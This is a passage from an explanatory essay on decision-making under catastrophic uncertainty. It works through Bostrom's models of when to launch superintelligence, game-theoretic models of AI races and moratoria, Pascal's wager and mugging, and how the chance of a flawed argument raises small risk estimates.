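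Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this moral view as the whole truth. He said it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that examining one part at a time is a reasonable way to approach a complicated question. In earlier papers he had taken the opposite approach, giving great weight to future generations. He also argued that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in future eras. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

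One reader tested how much the assumption matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls 10% a year, this lengthens the best wait from eight months in the basic model to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, but by the model's formula the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. This seems the most damaging result for anyone who wants to use the model to argue for speed, because even a modest concern for later generations would justify a wait that greatly reduces the risk and still leaves people with about a thousand years to live.

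Another reader objected to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years is rated the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first option monstrous, but the second seems worse to anyone who cares about the future, because the survivors of the first could rebuild.

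Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. He added that choosing people to kill may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers match. Some people also object to very unequal outcomes, and the first deal is more unequal, though few people would prefer extinction because it treats everyone equally. These replies are reasonable, but accepting them means accepting that life expectancy leaves out a lot that matters.

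Rerunning the basic model every year doesn't postpone the launch forever, as long as safety research goes as expected. The same reader worried that it might, because a three-year wait today could become another three-year wait next year if the population still has 40 years left on average. But if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, for example, the wait is 7.3 years. A year later, the risk is 40% and the launch level is still 9.8%, so the wait is 6.3 years.

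The worry is more serious if research disappoints. If the risk is still 50% after a year, and the government still expects a 20% fall over the next year, it will again plan to wait 7.3 years. It should instead lower its estimate of r, which would raise the level of risk it accepts. Bostrom describes two other possible causes of endless delay. People may care much more about today's danger than about the same danger a year from now, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Or each new group of leaders may be too young and healthy to feel any urgency.

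Other readers thought Bostrom neglected ways to lengthen life without superintelligence. He does model a fall in ordinary death rates, which makes longer waits worthwhile, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. In reply, he agreed that better medicine, or better ways to preserve people after death, would justify waiting longer, though he noted that technical progress has been slow.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the models do not by themselves support any policy. The models assume that a single decision-maker can set the launch date, and he lists many ways a real pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, push development into secret military programmes, or let computing power build up so that progress is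 explosive once the pause ends. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and several apply much less to a short pause by a leading developer than to a worldwide ban.

### Counting future generations

For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, ordinary deaths are no longer the main cost of waiting. What matters is the chance that something else destroys humanity before the launch. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of launching. If the yearly background risk is h and a successful launch would end it, the best level of risk at which to launch is

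P* = h / (h + r)

This is Bostrom's rule with h in place of m0 and m1 set to zero. Suppose again that AI risk falls 20% a year from 50%. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, P* is about 0.45% and the wait is 21 years, compared with 7.3 years in Bostrom's basic model. If the background risk is 1% a year, P* is about 4.3% and the wait is 11 years.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Under the formulas, an individual has more reason to hurry because their yearly chance of dying is much higher than humanity's yearly chance of extinction. A developer whose leaders care mostly about their own lifespans might therefore launch too early from humanity's point of view, even if everyone agreed about the risk.

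### Growth and extinction risk together

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) examines how much risk of human extinction people should accept for the faster economic growth that AI could bring. In the model that Bostrom summarises, society faces a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as it uses the AI, and a planner chooses when to stop using it.

A simplified version shows how the trade-off works. Let g be the yearly growth rate with AI, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Using the AI for a little longer is worthwhile while

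g > δ × v

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises until it is time to stop. Suppose growth is 10% a year, the extinction risk is 1% a year and v starts at 6. The planner should stop when v reaches 10. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), this takes 40 years, by which time people are about 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a coefficient of 2 instead of 1 in the standard economic formula), the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

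Both versions use the same growth rate and yearly danger, and differ only in how much people who are already rich would gain from more money. Evidence about AI can't settle that. Bostrom reports that Jones found the best stopping time to be highly sensitive to this assumption. Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers ordinary death rates, because the benefit is then longer life, which keeps its value much better than extra consumption as people get richer.

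The constant yearly risk leaves out the possibility that safety research reduces the danger, which is the main reason to wait in Bostrom's model. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends Jones's work to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of best pauses. The program had stopped at a plan that was better than similar plans but not the best overall. In the corrected results, a pause is best in some cases where the original results had none. Other timing models can have the same problem, because a small change to a plan may not help even when a much longer wait would, so an analyst should search the whole range of dates.

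### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger AI model could help build the next one. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes outside testing and a government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

Amodei's wait is much shorter than most of those in Bostrom's tables. It would also be repeated each time a much stronger model arrived, whereas Bostrom models a single launch. Repeated waits give evaluators several chances to learn and change course, which is valuable if each model provides evidence about the next. They help less if one model is so capable that its first serious failure leaves no chance to change course.

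Bostrom's numbers give a rough idea of what one such wait might achieve. Suppose the risk is 20% when the wait begins. If it falls by 70% a year, his fastest rate for a new system, it would be about 16% after 60 days and 15% after 90. At that rate, the full 90 days would be worthwhile in the basic model for any starting risk above about 3%. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, 90 days would lower it from 20% to 19.5%. The case for a short wait therefore depends on researchers learning unusually fast in the first few months, or on a test that could stop the next step.

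The government would also have to act on its findings before the wait ended. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If officials need six months to interpret a worrying test result, a wait that expires automatically after 90 days gives them very little option value. A rule that kept the wait in force until the model passed would give them more, but would also make an indefinite delay more likely.

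## When the scenarios are other actors' choices

A government deciding whether to wait often has rivals making the same decision. An analyst can add columns for "the rival stops" and "the rival races", but these differ from Easy, Workable and Hard because a rival tries to guess what the government will do and may change its plans when it finds out. The analyst therefore can't estimate the chance that the rival will race without considering what the rival expects the government to do.

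Game theory deals with this by putting both sides' payoffs in the table. The analyst looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. Such an outcome is stable, but it can be bad for everyone. Two governments can each pick the option that is best for them whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had both picked the alternative.

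### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The best-known game with this result is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed it at RAND in 1950, according to Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each player either cooperates or defects. What makes the game a prisoner's dilemma is how each player ranks the four outcomes, from best to worst:

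defect alone > both cooperate > both defect > cooperate alone

Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so it is dominant, yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

In a *stag hunt*, the order of the first two outcomes is reversed. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help, but a hunter who tries for the stag alone goes hungry. There are two stable outcomes, one in which both hunt the stag and one in which both hunt rabbits.

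Nuclear weapons can produce either game. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, gives simple numbers for building the weapons and for using them.

| Payoff to one country | Building the weapons | Using them |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It acts alone | 1 | −2 |
| Both act | −1 | −4 |
| Only its rival acts | −2 | −5 |

Building missiles lowers a country's payoff by 1, but a country that builds alone can take 2 from its rival, so building is the dominant strategy. Striking first is worse than peace because the rival can retaliate. But a country that expects an attack would rather strike, since this destroys some of the rival's missiles. The choice of whether to use the missiles is therefore a stag hunt, and peace is stable as long as each side trusts the other to hold back.

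### The payoffs of an AI race

People who think a pause on superintelligence is impossible usually describe the race to build it as a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is one depends on the payoffs. Suppose the payoff is W for winning the race, −W for losing it, and −D for each side if they lose control of the AI. The probability of losing control is p, whether one side races or both do. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the formulas, with two examples in which W is 10 and D is 100.

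| Payoff to one side | Formula | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | (1 − p)W − pD | 4.5 | −12 |
| Both race | −pD | −5 | −20 |
| Only its rival races | −(1 − p)W − pD | −14.5 | −28 |

If the rival races, racing is always better, by (1 − p)W. The danger is there either way, and a side that stops also loses the race. If the rival stops, racing is better only when (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which means

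p < W / (W + D)

If D is ten times W, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that limit and a stag hunt above it. In the stag hunt, racing no longer dominates, and both sides stopping is a stable outcome.

The blog post uses the same payoffs but sets D at nine times W, which gives a limit of 10%. It was partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives a limit of 50% only if losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good. Someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad would get a limit of 1%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also argues that the race is a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and adds the danger of war between great powers to that of losing control.

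A stable outcome is still not guaranteed. If a government thinks its rival will stop with probability s, and that its own choice won't affect this, stopping has the higher expected value only when

s > (1 − p)W / (pD)

With D ten times W, a 10% risk means a government needs to be 90% sure that its rival will stop, while a 20% risk means it needs to be only 40% sure. According to the blog post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. At 10%, the game would only just be a stag hunt, and a government would need a great deal of trust in its rival before it stopped.

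The post also correctly notes that the limit on p stays the same if losing is much worse than winning is good, but the trust required rises. If the payoff for losing is −50 instead of −10 and the risk is 20%, a government has to be 67% sure that its rival will stop. Fear of losing makes the good outcome harder to reach, though it does not turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

We can't tell from public statements which game the players are in. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Amodei called for slowing AI development in September 2026, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer that everyone stop. The two games differ in what each player would do if it were sure the others had stopped.

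The payoffs rest on the simplifying assumptions that both sides choose once, at the same time, and that the first superintelligence determines the outcome, so a loser's unsafe AI can do no further harm. If it could, according to the post, stopping might become the best choice whatever the rival does.

The assumption that p is the same whether one side races or both do also matters. Suppose the risk is 20% with one racer but 30% with two, because competition leaves less time for safety work. If the rival races, joining in is worth −30 and stopping is worth −28. Stopping is also better if the rival stops, so it is now dominant. The usual argument for racing therefore holds only if the rival is frightening and the extra danger from joining the race is small compared with the prize.

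### The argument that pausing is dominated

In 2026 an opponent of pauses argued that stopping is a dominated choice for any self-preserving actor, no matter how dangerous superintelligence may be. The argument has three main steps.

Players can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by threatening to defect in later rounds against anyone who cheats. The folk theorem shows that this works if they care enough about the future. But the first country to build superintelligence might gain a permanent advantage, and then there would be no later round in which to punish it.

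Cooperation can last in a game that eventually ends, but it breaks down when everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Abraham and colleagues model a race in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most work, may arrive in any round. They find that cooperation can last if the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is low enough and, in the meantime, players do better when all are cautious than when all accelerate.

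Opponents of pauses can partly answer that the game does not end at random, because a country can bring the end closer by cheating. This is missing from the model, where accelerating raises a country's chance of being first but not the chance that AGI arrives in that round. But the folk theorem matters only if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, since in a stag hunt mutual stopping is stable even if the game is played once.

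The second step is that nobody can verify a pause. A secret nuclear programme tends to leave evidence, but an AI project could look like ordinary research until it crossed the decisive threshold. One critic replied that countries could agree not to build very advanced chip factories or giant data centres, which are hard to hide. The opponent answered that a limit on computing power works only while capability depends on computing power, and a better algorithm could change that.

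Fudenberg and Koh show how slow detection can be before cooperation fails. In their model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can *pace*, which means advancing no faster than safety does. If the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the two limits are

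pacing can last if the yearly risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β)

racing by both stops being stable if the yearly risk is above (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of full development speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If g is one half, α is 20% a year and β is 10% a year, pacing is unstable when the yearly risk is below 5%. Both racing and pacing are stable between 5% and 10%, and only pacing is stable above 10%.

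Those limits apply when each firm can see the other's progress at once. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new models stay hidden until it deploys them. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 30% a year, a yearly risk of 6% sustains pacing only if the delay is less than about ten and a half months. At 9% the delay can be about six years, and from 10% upwards pacing can survive any delay. (With a delay, though, mutual racing is stable at every level of risk.)

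So a pause can survive imperfect monitoring if the danger is great enough. This result depends on profits growing smoothly, so that a cheat gains an advantage during the delay but does not win outright. The opponent assumes that a cheat could win outright, in which case detecting the cheating afterwards would be useless.

The third step applies minimax regret to the whole range of probabilities. The opponent argues that racing has the smaller worst-case regret because a country that pauses could miss an enormous prize. A reader objected that the winner might be the AI itself rather than any country. The opponent conceded that winning is a reward in the model, and that a possible catastrophe would make winning a lottery instead.

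Given this concession, the third step seems to fail. With W at 10 and D at 100, the regret from stopping is never more than 10. Racing against a rival who would have stopped causes more regret than that if the probability of losing control is above 20/110, or about 18%. Anyone who uses minimax regret and can't rule out a risk that high should therefore stop. Even if stopping had the larger worst-case regret, it would not be dominated, because it is the better choice when the rival stops and the risk is above about 9%.

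The opponent also warned that the people most likely to break a pause would be the most reckless. This objection is stronger because the risk would then be higher if the rival built superintelligence than if a careful country did.

### When a shared loss drops out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about a race that has already started. Two players are deciding when to deploy AGI. The leader, who deploys first, pays a cost I and succeeds with probability π. Success is worth V, and the other player, the follower, gets a share S of it. If the leader fails, both players lose D.

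Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player rushes to deploy when leading is better than following. The term (1 − π)D is in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison, and the players rush once V is above

I / [(1 − 2S)π]

But deploying has a positive expected value for the leader only when V is above

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Suppose π is 80%, I is 8, D is 100 and the follower gets nothing. Players rush once V is above 10, although deployment is worthwhile only above 35. If V is 20, the leader expects −12 and the follower −20, so each tries to lead, even though both would get 0 if nobody deployed. Raising D to 1,000 moves the top of the region from 35 to 260 and leaves the bottom at 10. In this model, a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone from rushing, but it widens the range of V in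 which deployment is irrational for the group.

The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. In the AI race above, the loss −pD likewise drops out when the rival races, but it counts in full when the rival stops. In Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons, if waiting means survival, the value needed to justify a first strike is [I + (1 − π)D]/π, which rises with D and equals the leader's break-even value when S is zero. Tan attributes the difference from Abraham and colleagues to the assumption about the rival, since they study countries still choosing whether to race, while Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given.

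The cancellation also requires both players' AI to be equally risky. If a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, D reappears as an extra reason to race, which Tan calls the "saviour premium":

D × (π of its own system − π of the rival's system)

With D at 100 and success probabilities of 80% and 70%, the premium is 10 points. The players most worried about catastrophe may therefore be the most eager to develop the technology first. If both sides think their own system is safer, at least one of them is racing because of a mistaken belief.

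Tan proposes changing the payoffs. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 42% of the prize would stop players from deploying before it was good for both of them together. A deployer could also post a bond that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. The bond would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to match the full social cost, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much against global ruin.

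*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a danger that depends on firms' choices. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry is split among more firms, a larger share of its resources goes to speed, so AGI is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

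A firm can rationally stay in the race even when winning has a negative expected payoff. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 400 in a disaster, and competition has pushed the risk of disaster to 30%. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400, or −50. If a rival wins, the firm's expected payoff is −120, so it still prefers to win. In an account by UChicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda similarly explains that a firm that leaves the race would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it may as well stay and hope to win.

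This reasoning, like Tan's, assumes that somebody else will build AGI. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow rivals to respond. If a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris. A firm that treated "my rivals race" as a fixed column in its payoff table would miss this benefit. In the model, AI companies also have a self-interested reason to ask for regulation, since rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to cut corners.

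### When a moratorium serves both sides

Abraham and colleagues give a condition for the race to stop being a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and AGI is certain to arrive. The first country to get there receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost c. A country that develops at the normal pace against an accelerating rival comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Both choosing the normal pace is stable if

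c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the countries can cooperate when c is above 20. Sharing the benefits more equally lowers this threshold, as does anything that makes acceleration less likely to win. The shared cost matters because each country compares accelerating with a world where neither does.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a similar comparison for a moratorium on superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that pauses and wins has none. They measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. Four results are possible:

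- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, each wants to do what the other does, and both prefer pausing.
- In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it.

Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on the model's scale). The paper's formulas imply that both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. They are in the Trust game if this ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, and both pause if it is higher. If one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, ratios between about 1.4 and 3.6 lead to Subversion. A lead can make a moratorium harder to keep because the state behind has more to gain from cutting corners.

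The model's results favour a pause partly because a state that pauses can still win the prize. If two evenly matched states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. A state that races while its rival pauses raises that chance only to about 82%, and takes on the 15% risk. A permanent ban would need a different calculation, because neither state could then expect to win. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder to achieve.

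They argue that the conditions for a moratorium may be getting closer because people increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious danger. Their evidence includes opinion polls, open letters and the creation of AI safety institutes. This shows growing concern, but not whether leaders in Washington or Beijing think a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad for them as a safe win would be good, or half as bad. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by Roussel and colleagues about the paper, says that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain from racing. The essay claims only that self-interest does not rule out a moratorium, and does not predict one.

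The United States and China may want different things from AI. A reader of the essay objected that China is mainly interested in spreading cheap AI through its industry, and that the race to superintelligence is mostly an American idea. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also questions whether a race is under way, although the US government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. If China is not racing, the American government should use the column in which its rival stops. In that column, if D is ten times W, racing is the worse choice at any risk above 9%. Starting a race could also give China a reason to join it.

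## Checking whether one very unlikely scenario decides the result

After adding columns for its rivals' choices, a government can add more, and the method doesn't limit how far-fetched they are. Suppose an adviser proposes a scenario called Jackpot, in which deploying the technology at once leads to discoveries that benefit people for billions of years. The adviser gives Jackpot a probability of one in a million and scores the option Go at a billion in that scenario, on a scale that used to stop at 100. The other three scenarios stay equally likely.

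| Option | Easy | Workable | Hard | Jackpot | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,033 |
| Delay | 85 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 62 |
| Ban | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Jackpot adds 1,000 points to Go, which now wins easily. Evidence about safety no longer affects the choice, because Go would still be worth 1,000 points if Hard were certain whenever Jackpot did not occur.

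The simplest check is to delete the unlikely scenario's column from the payoff table and see whether the choice changes. Here it does, so the next step is to find the break-even probability. Delay leads Go by about 28 points without Jackpot, and dividing 28 by the billion points at stake in Jackpot gives roughly one in 35 million. The government should therefore choose Go if Jackpot's probability is one in a million and Delay if it is one in a hundred million. It is hard to imagine what evidence an adviser could use to decide which of these is right.

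Giving up probabilities makes the problem worse under most rules. Minimax regret picks Go however unlikely Jackpot is, because the other two options score almost a billion points less in that scenario. Assigning equal probabilities also leads to Go, as does Hurwicz's rule with almost any weight on the best case. Maximin still picks Ban, but adding a far-fetched scenario in which Ban loses a billion points would change that.

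The analyst should also check the payoff of a billion for Jackpot. On a scale built from gambles, this number means that the government would give up the full benefits of a safe technology, worth 100, for slightly more than a one-in-ten-million chance of Jackpot and a catastrophe otherwise. If the government would refuse this trade, it has entered the wrong number. An adviser can still defend the billion if they measure payoffs in lives or years of happiness and think ten times as many are always ten times as good.

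### Pascal's wager

The first table of this kind is more than 350 years old. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal left notes arguing that people should believe in God, or at least try to, because it is the best bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's description of the wager as "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory". In modern terms the payoffs are:

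| Option | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Infinite | a |
| Wager against God | b | c |

Here a, b and c are finite. Pascal began with the dominance argument described earlier, that a believer has nothing to lose, which requires a to be at least as large as c. He then imagined an opponent who replies, "I may perhaps wager too much", since a believer gives up some worldly pleasures. If that loss makes a even slightly smaller than c, wagering for God no longer dominates.

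His best-known argument uses expected value instead. If p is the probability that God exists,

EV(wager for God) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × a = ∞

EV(wager against God) = p × b + (1 − p) × c, which is finite

Wagering for God now has the higher expected value for any p above zero and any finite loss from believing, but only because the prize is infinite. The dominance argument would work just as well if heaven were only slightly better than ordinary life, but it fails if believing involves any loss.

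Critics object that the table needs more columns, because other gods are possible. Diderot wrote in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. James Cargile showed in 1966 how easy it is to add gods by imagining, for every number, a god who likes contemplating that number best. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. With such a god in the table, wagering against God also has a chance of an infinite reward.

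Some of Pascal's defenders answer that when several options have infinite expected value, people should choose the one with the best chance of the infinite reward. Pascal did not state this rule. George Schlesinger and William Lycan argue that a perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than a god with a favourite number, and so more probable. This is a reasonable way to dismiss the odder gods, but it helps much less in choosing between established religions.

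Antony Duff and Alan Hájek found a different problem, which remains even if Pascal's God is the only one in the table. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as wagering outright. So does wagering for God only if a lottery ticket wins. Someone who ignores the question still has some chance of becoming a believer, so ignoring it has infinite expected value too. Every option therefore has the same expected value, and the argument gives no reason to prefer belief.

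Bradley Monton replied in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* (2011) that if the coin lands tails, the person is back where they started and has the same reason to toss it again. Someone who keeps tossing will almost surely get heads eventually and wager for God. But repeated attempts don't make this almost certain under every such plan. If the person rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided die, then a 16-sided die and so on, wagering for God the first time a die lands on one, the chance that they ever do so is only one half.

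Other defenders point out that a 90% chance of heaven is obviously better than a 1% chance, so a theory that ranks them equally must be faulty. That seems right, and it is a good reason to keep infinity out of payoff tables. An official might score human extinction at minus infinity just to be cautious. If Go, Delay and Ban each carry some chance of extinction, all three are then worth minus infinity and the table can't rank them.

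### Pascal's mugging

Restricting the table to finite payoffs does not solve the problem, as Eliezer Yudkowsky showed in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are shorthand for very large numbers. Even with only three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger.

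The mugger can write this number in a few symbols. Yudkowsky was discussing a formal version of Occam's razor, which gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. A slightly longer threat can involve vastly more victims, so the payoff can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He worried that an AI that strictly followed such a rule would let threats that a person would dismiss override everything else.

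Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the idea into a dialogue with easier numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him tomorrow with extra days of happy life. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days, compared with the one day the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

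Pascal had a better answer earlier in the dialogue. He gave the mugger a one-in-a-thousand chance of honouring a modest promise. When the mugger then offered 2,000 times the money, Pascal replied that he thought this larger payment much less likely. If every tenfold increase in the promise makes it more than ten times less likely that the mugger will deliver, a bigger promise has a lower expected value than a smaller one. The mugger gets around this by asking for a single probability that he will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal makes the mistake of giving him one, and the mugger then names his figure.

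This defence doesn't always work, because evidence does support some claims of large payoffs. A person who gave every claim about a billion people a probability below one in a billion would have to dismiss good evidence of a coming pandemic.

### When opposite scenarios cancel

Another reply is that an equally unlikely scenario supports the opposite choice. One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely, since the stranger might kill the people only if he got the money. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third doubted that this holds for someone with such an obvious motive to lie.

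In the running example, suppose the government adds a scenario called Jinx, in which Go loses a billion points and the other options score 40. If Jinx also has a probability of one in a million, it takes away the 1,000 points that Jackpot added, and Delay wins again. In general, a pair of opposite scenarios with payoffs of V and −V adds

[p(Jackpot) − p(Jinx)] × V

to Go's expected value. For the pair to cancel, the gain and the loss must be the same size and the probabilities must be almost exactly equal. Jinx has to be at least 97% as likely as Jackpot for Delay to stay ahead. If it is only 90% as likely, Go keeps 100 of the 1,000 points and still wins. If the two payoffs were a trillion instead of a billion, Jinx would have to be at least 99.997% as likely.

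Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses this weakness in a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint will save humanity, because the brewery also makes vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill. The descendant gives the story a probability of one in a quadrillion. But about ten quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

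The stranger adds that every choice is like this. Driving to one shop might mean crashing into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange packaging might make some future leader more aggressive, so the two dangers balance out. The stranger replies that having a story about each shop doesn't make the two stories equally plausible, and even the smallest difference in plausibility would outweigh the price of the groceries.

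Whether he is right depends on the evidence, as in Hilary Greaves's cases of cluelessness. If there is no reason to think that going to one shop is more likely to lead to disaster than going to the other, the dangers cancel. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point with the example of dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for this to destroy the world, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it.

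The probabilities stop being equal once there is a specific mechanism on one side. Switching on a particle collider creates conditions that some physical theories treat as dangerous, and leaving it off does not. The diplomat and the orange packaging fall somewhere in between. Each story describes a mechanism, but anyone could invent a hundred more, and nobody could say which way they would lean overall. An analyst can't assume that they cancel exactly, but also has no credible estimate of the difference to put in the table. (Whether a decision-maker may simply ignore very small differences in probability depends on the decision rule.)

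### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Sometimes a far-fetched scenario is in the table because a scientific report gives it a tiny probability. Ord and his co-authors point out that the report's figure is really the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

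Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Multiplying these gives one in a million, and the case where the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion. The reader's overall estimate is therefore about a thousand times higher than the report's.

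A very unlikely scenario can reverse a decision. In the earlier case where Easy has a probability of 80%, Go beats Delay by 80 points to 78. Suppose Go might also cause a disaster that would subtract 10 million points. If the probability of disaster is one in a billion, it lowers Go's value by only 0.01 points. If the probability is one in a million, it lowers Go's value by 10 points, and Delay is clearly better.

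A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. The underlying theory can also be wrong, or the model can leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored the reactions of one form of lithium.

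*Probing the Improbable* uses particle colliders as its main example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists estimated that its chance of producing a form of matter that could consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it failed somewhere. The argument did contain a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, even though people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year.

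Physicists have offered much smaller numbers in conversation. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. No chain of human reasoning is that reliable, so we can learn very little from the figure about how likely a disaster is.

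Adding a second, independent argument lowers the risk far more than making the first more precise. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, there is a one-in-a-million chance that both are. With the same one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if both are wrong, the total risk drops from about one in a million to about two in a billion. Mangano took roughly this approach in a published analysis, arguing that any black holes would evaporate, that they would be harmless even if they didn't, and that white dwarf stars would have shown signs of the danger if both arguments were wrong.

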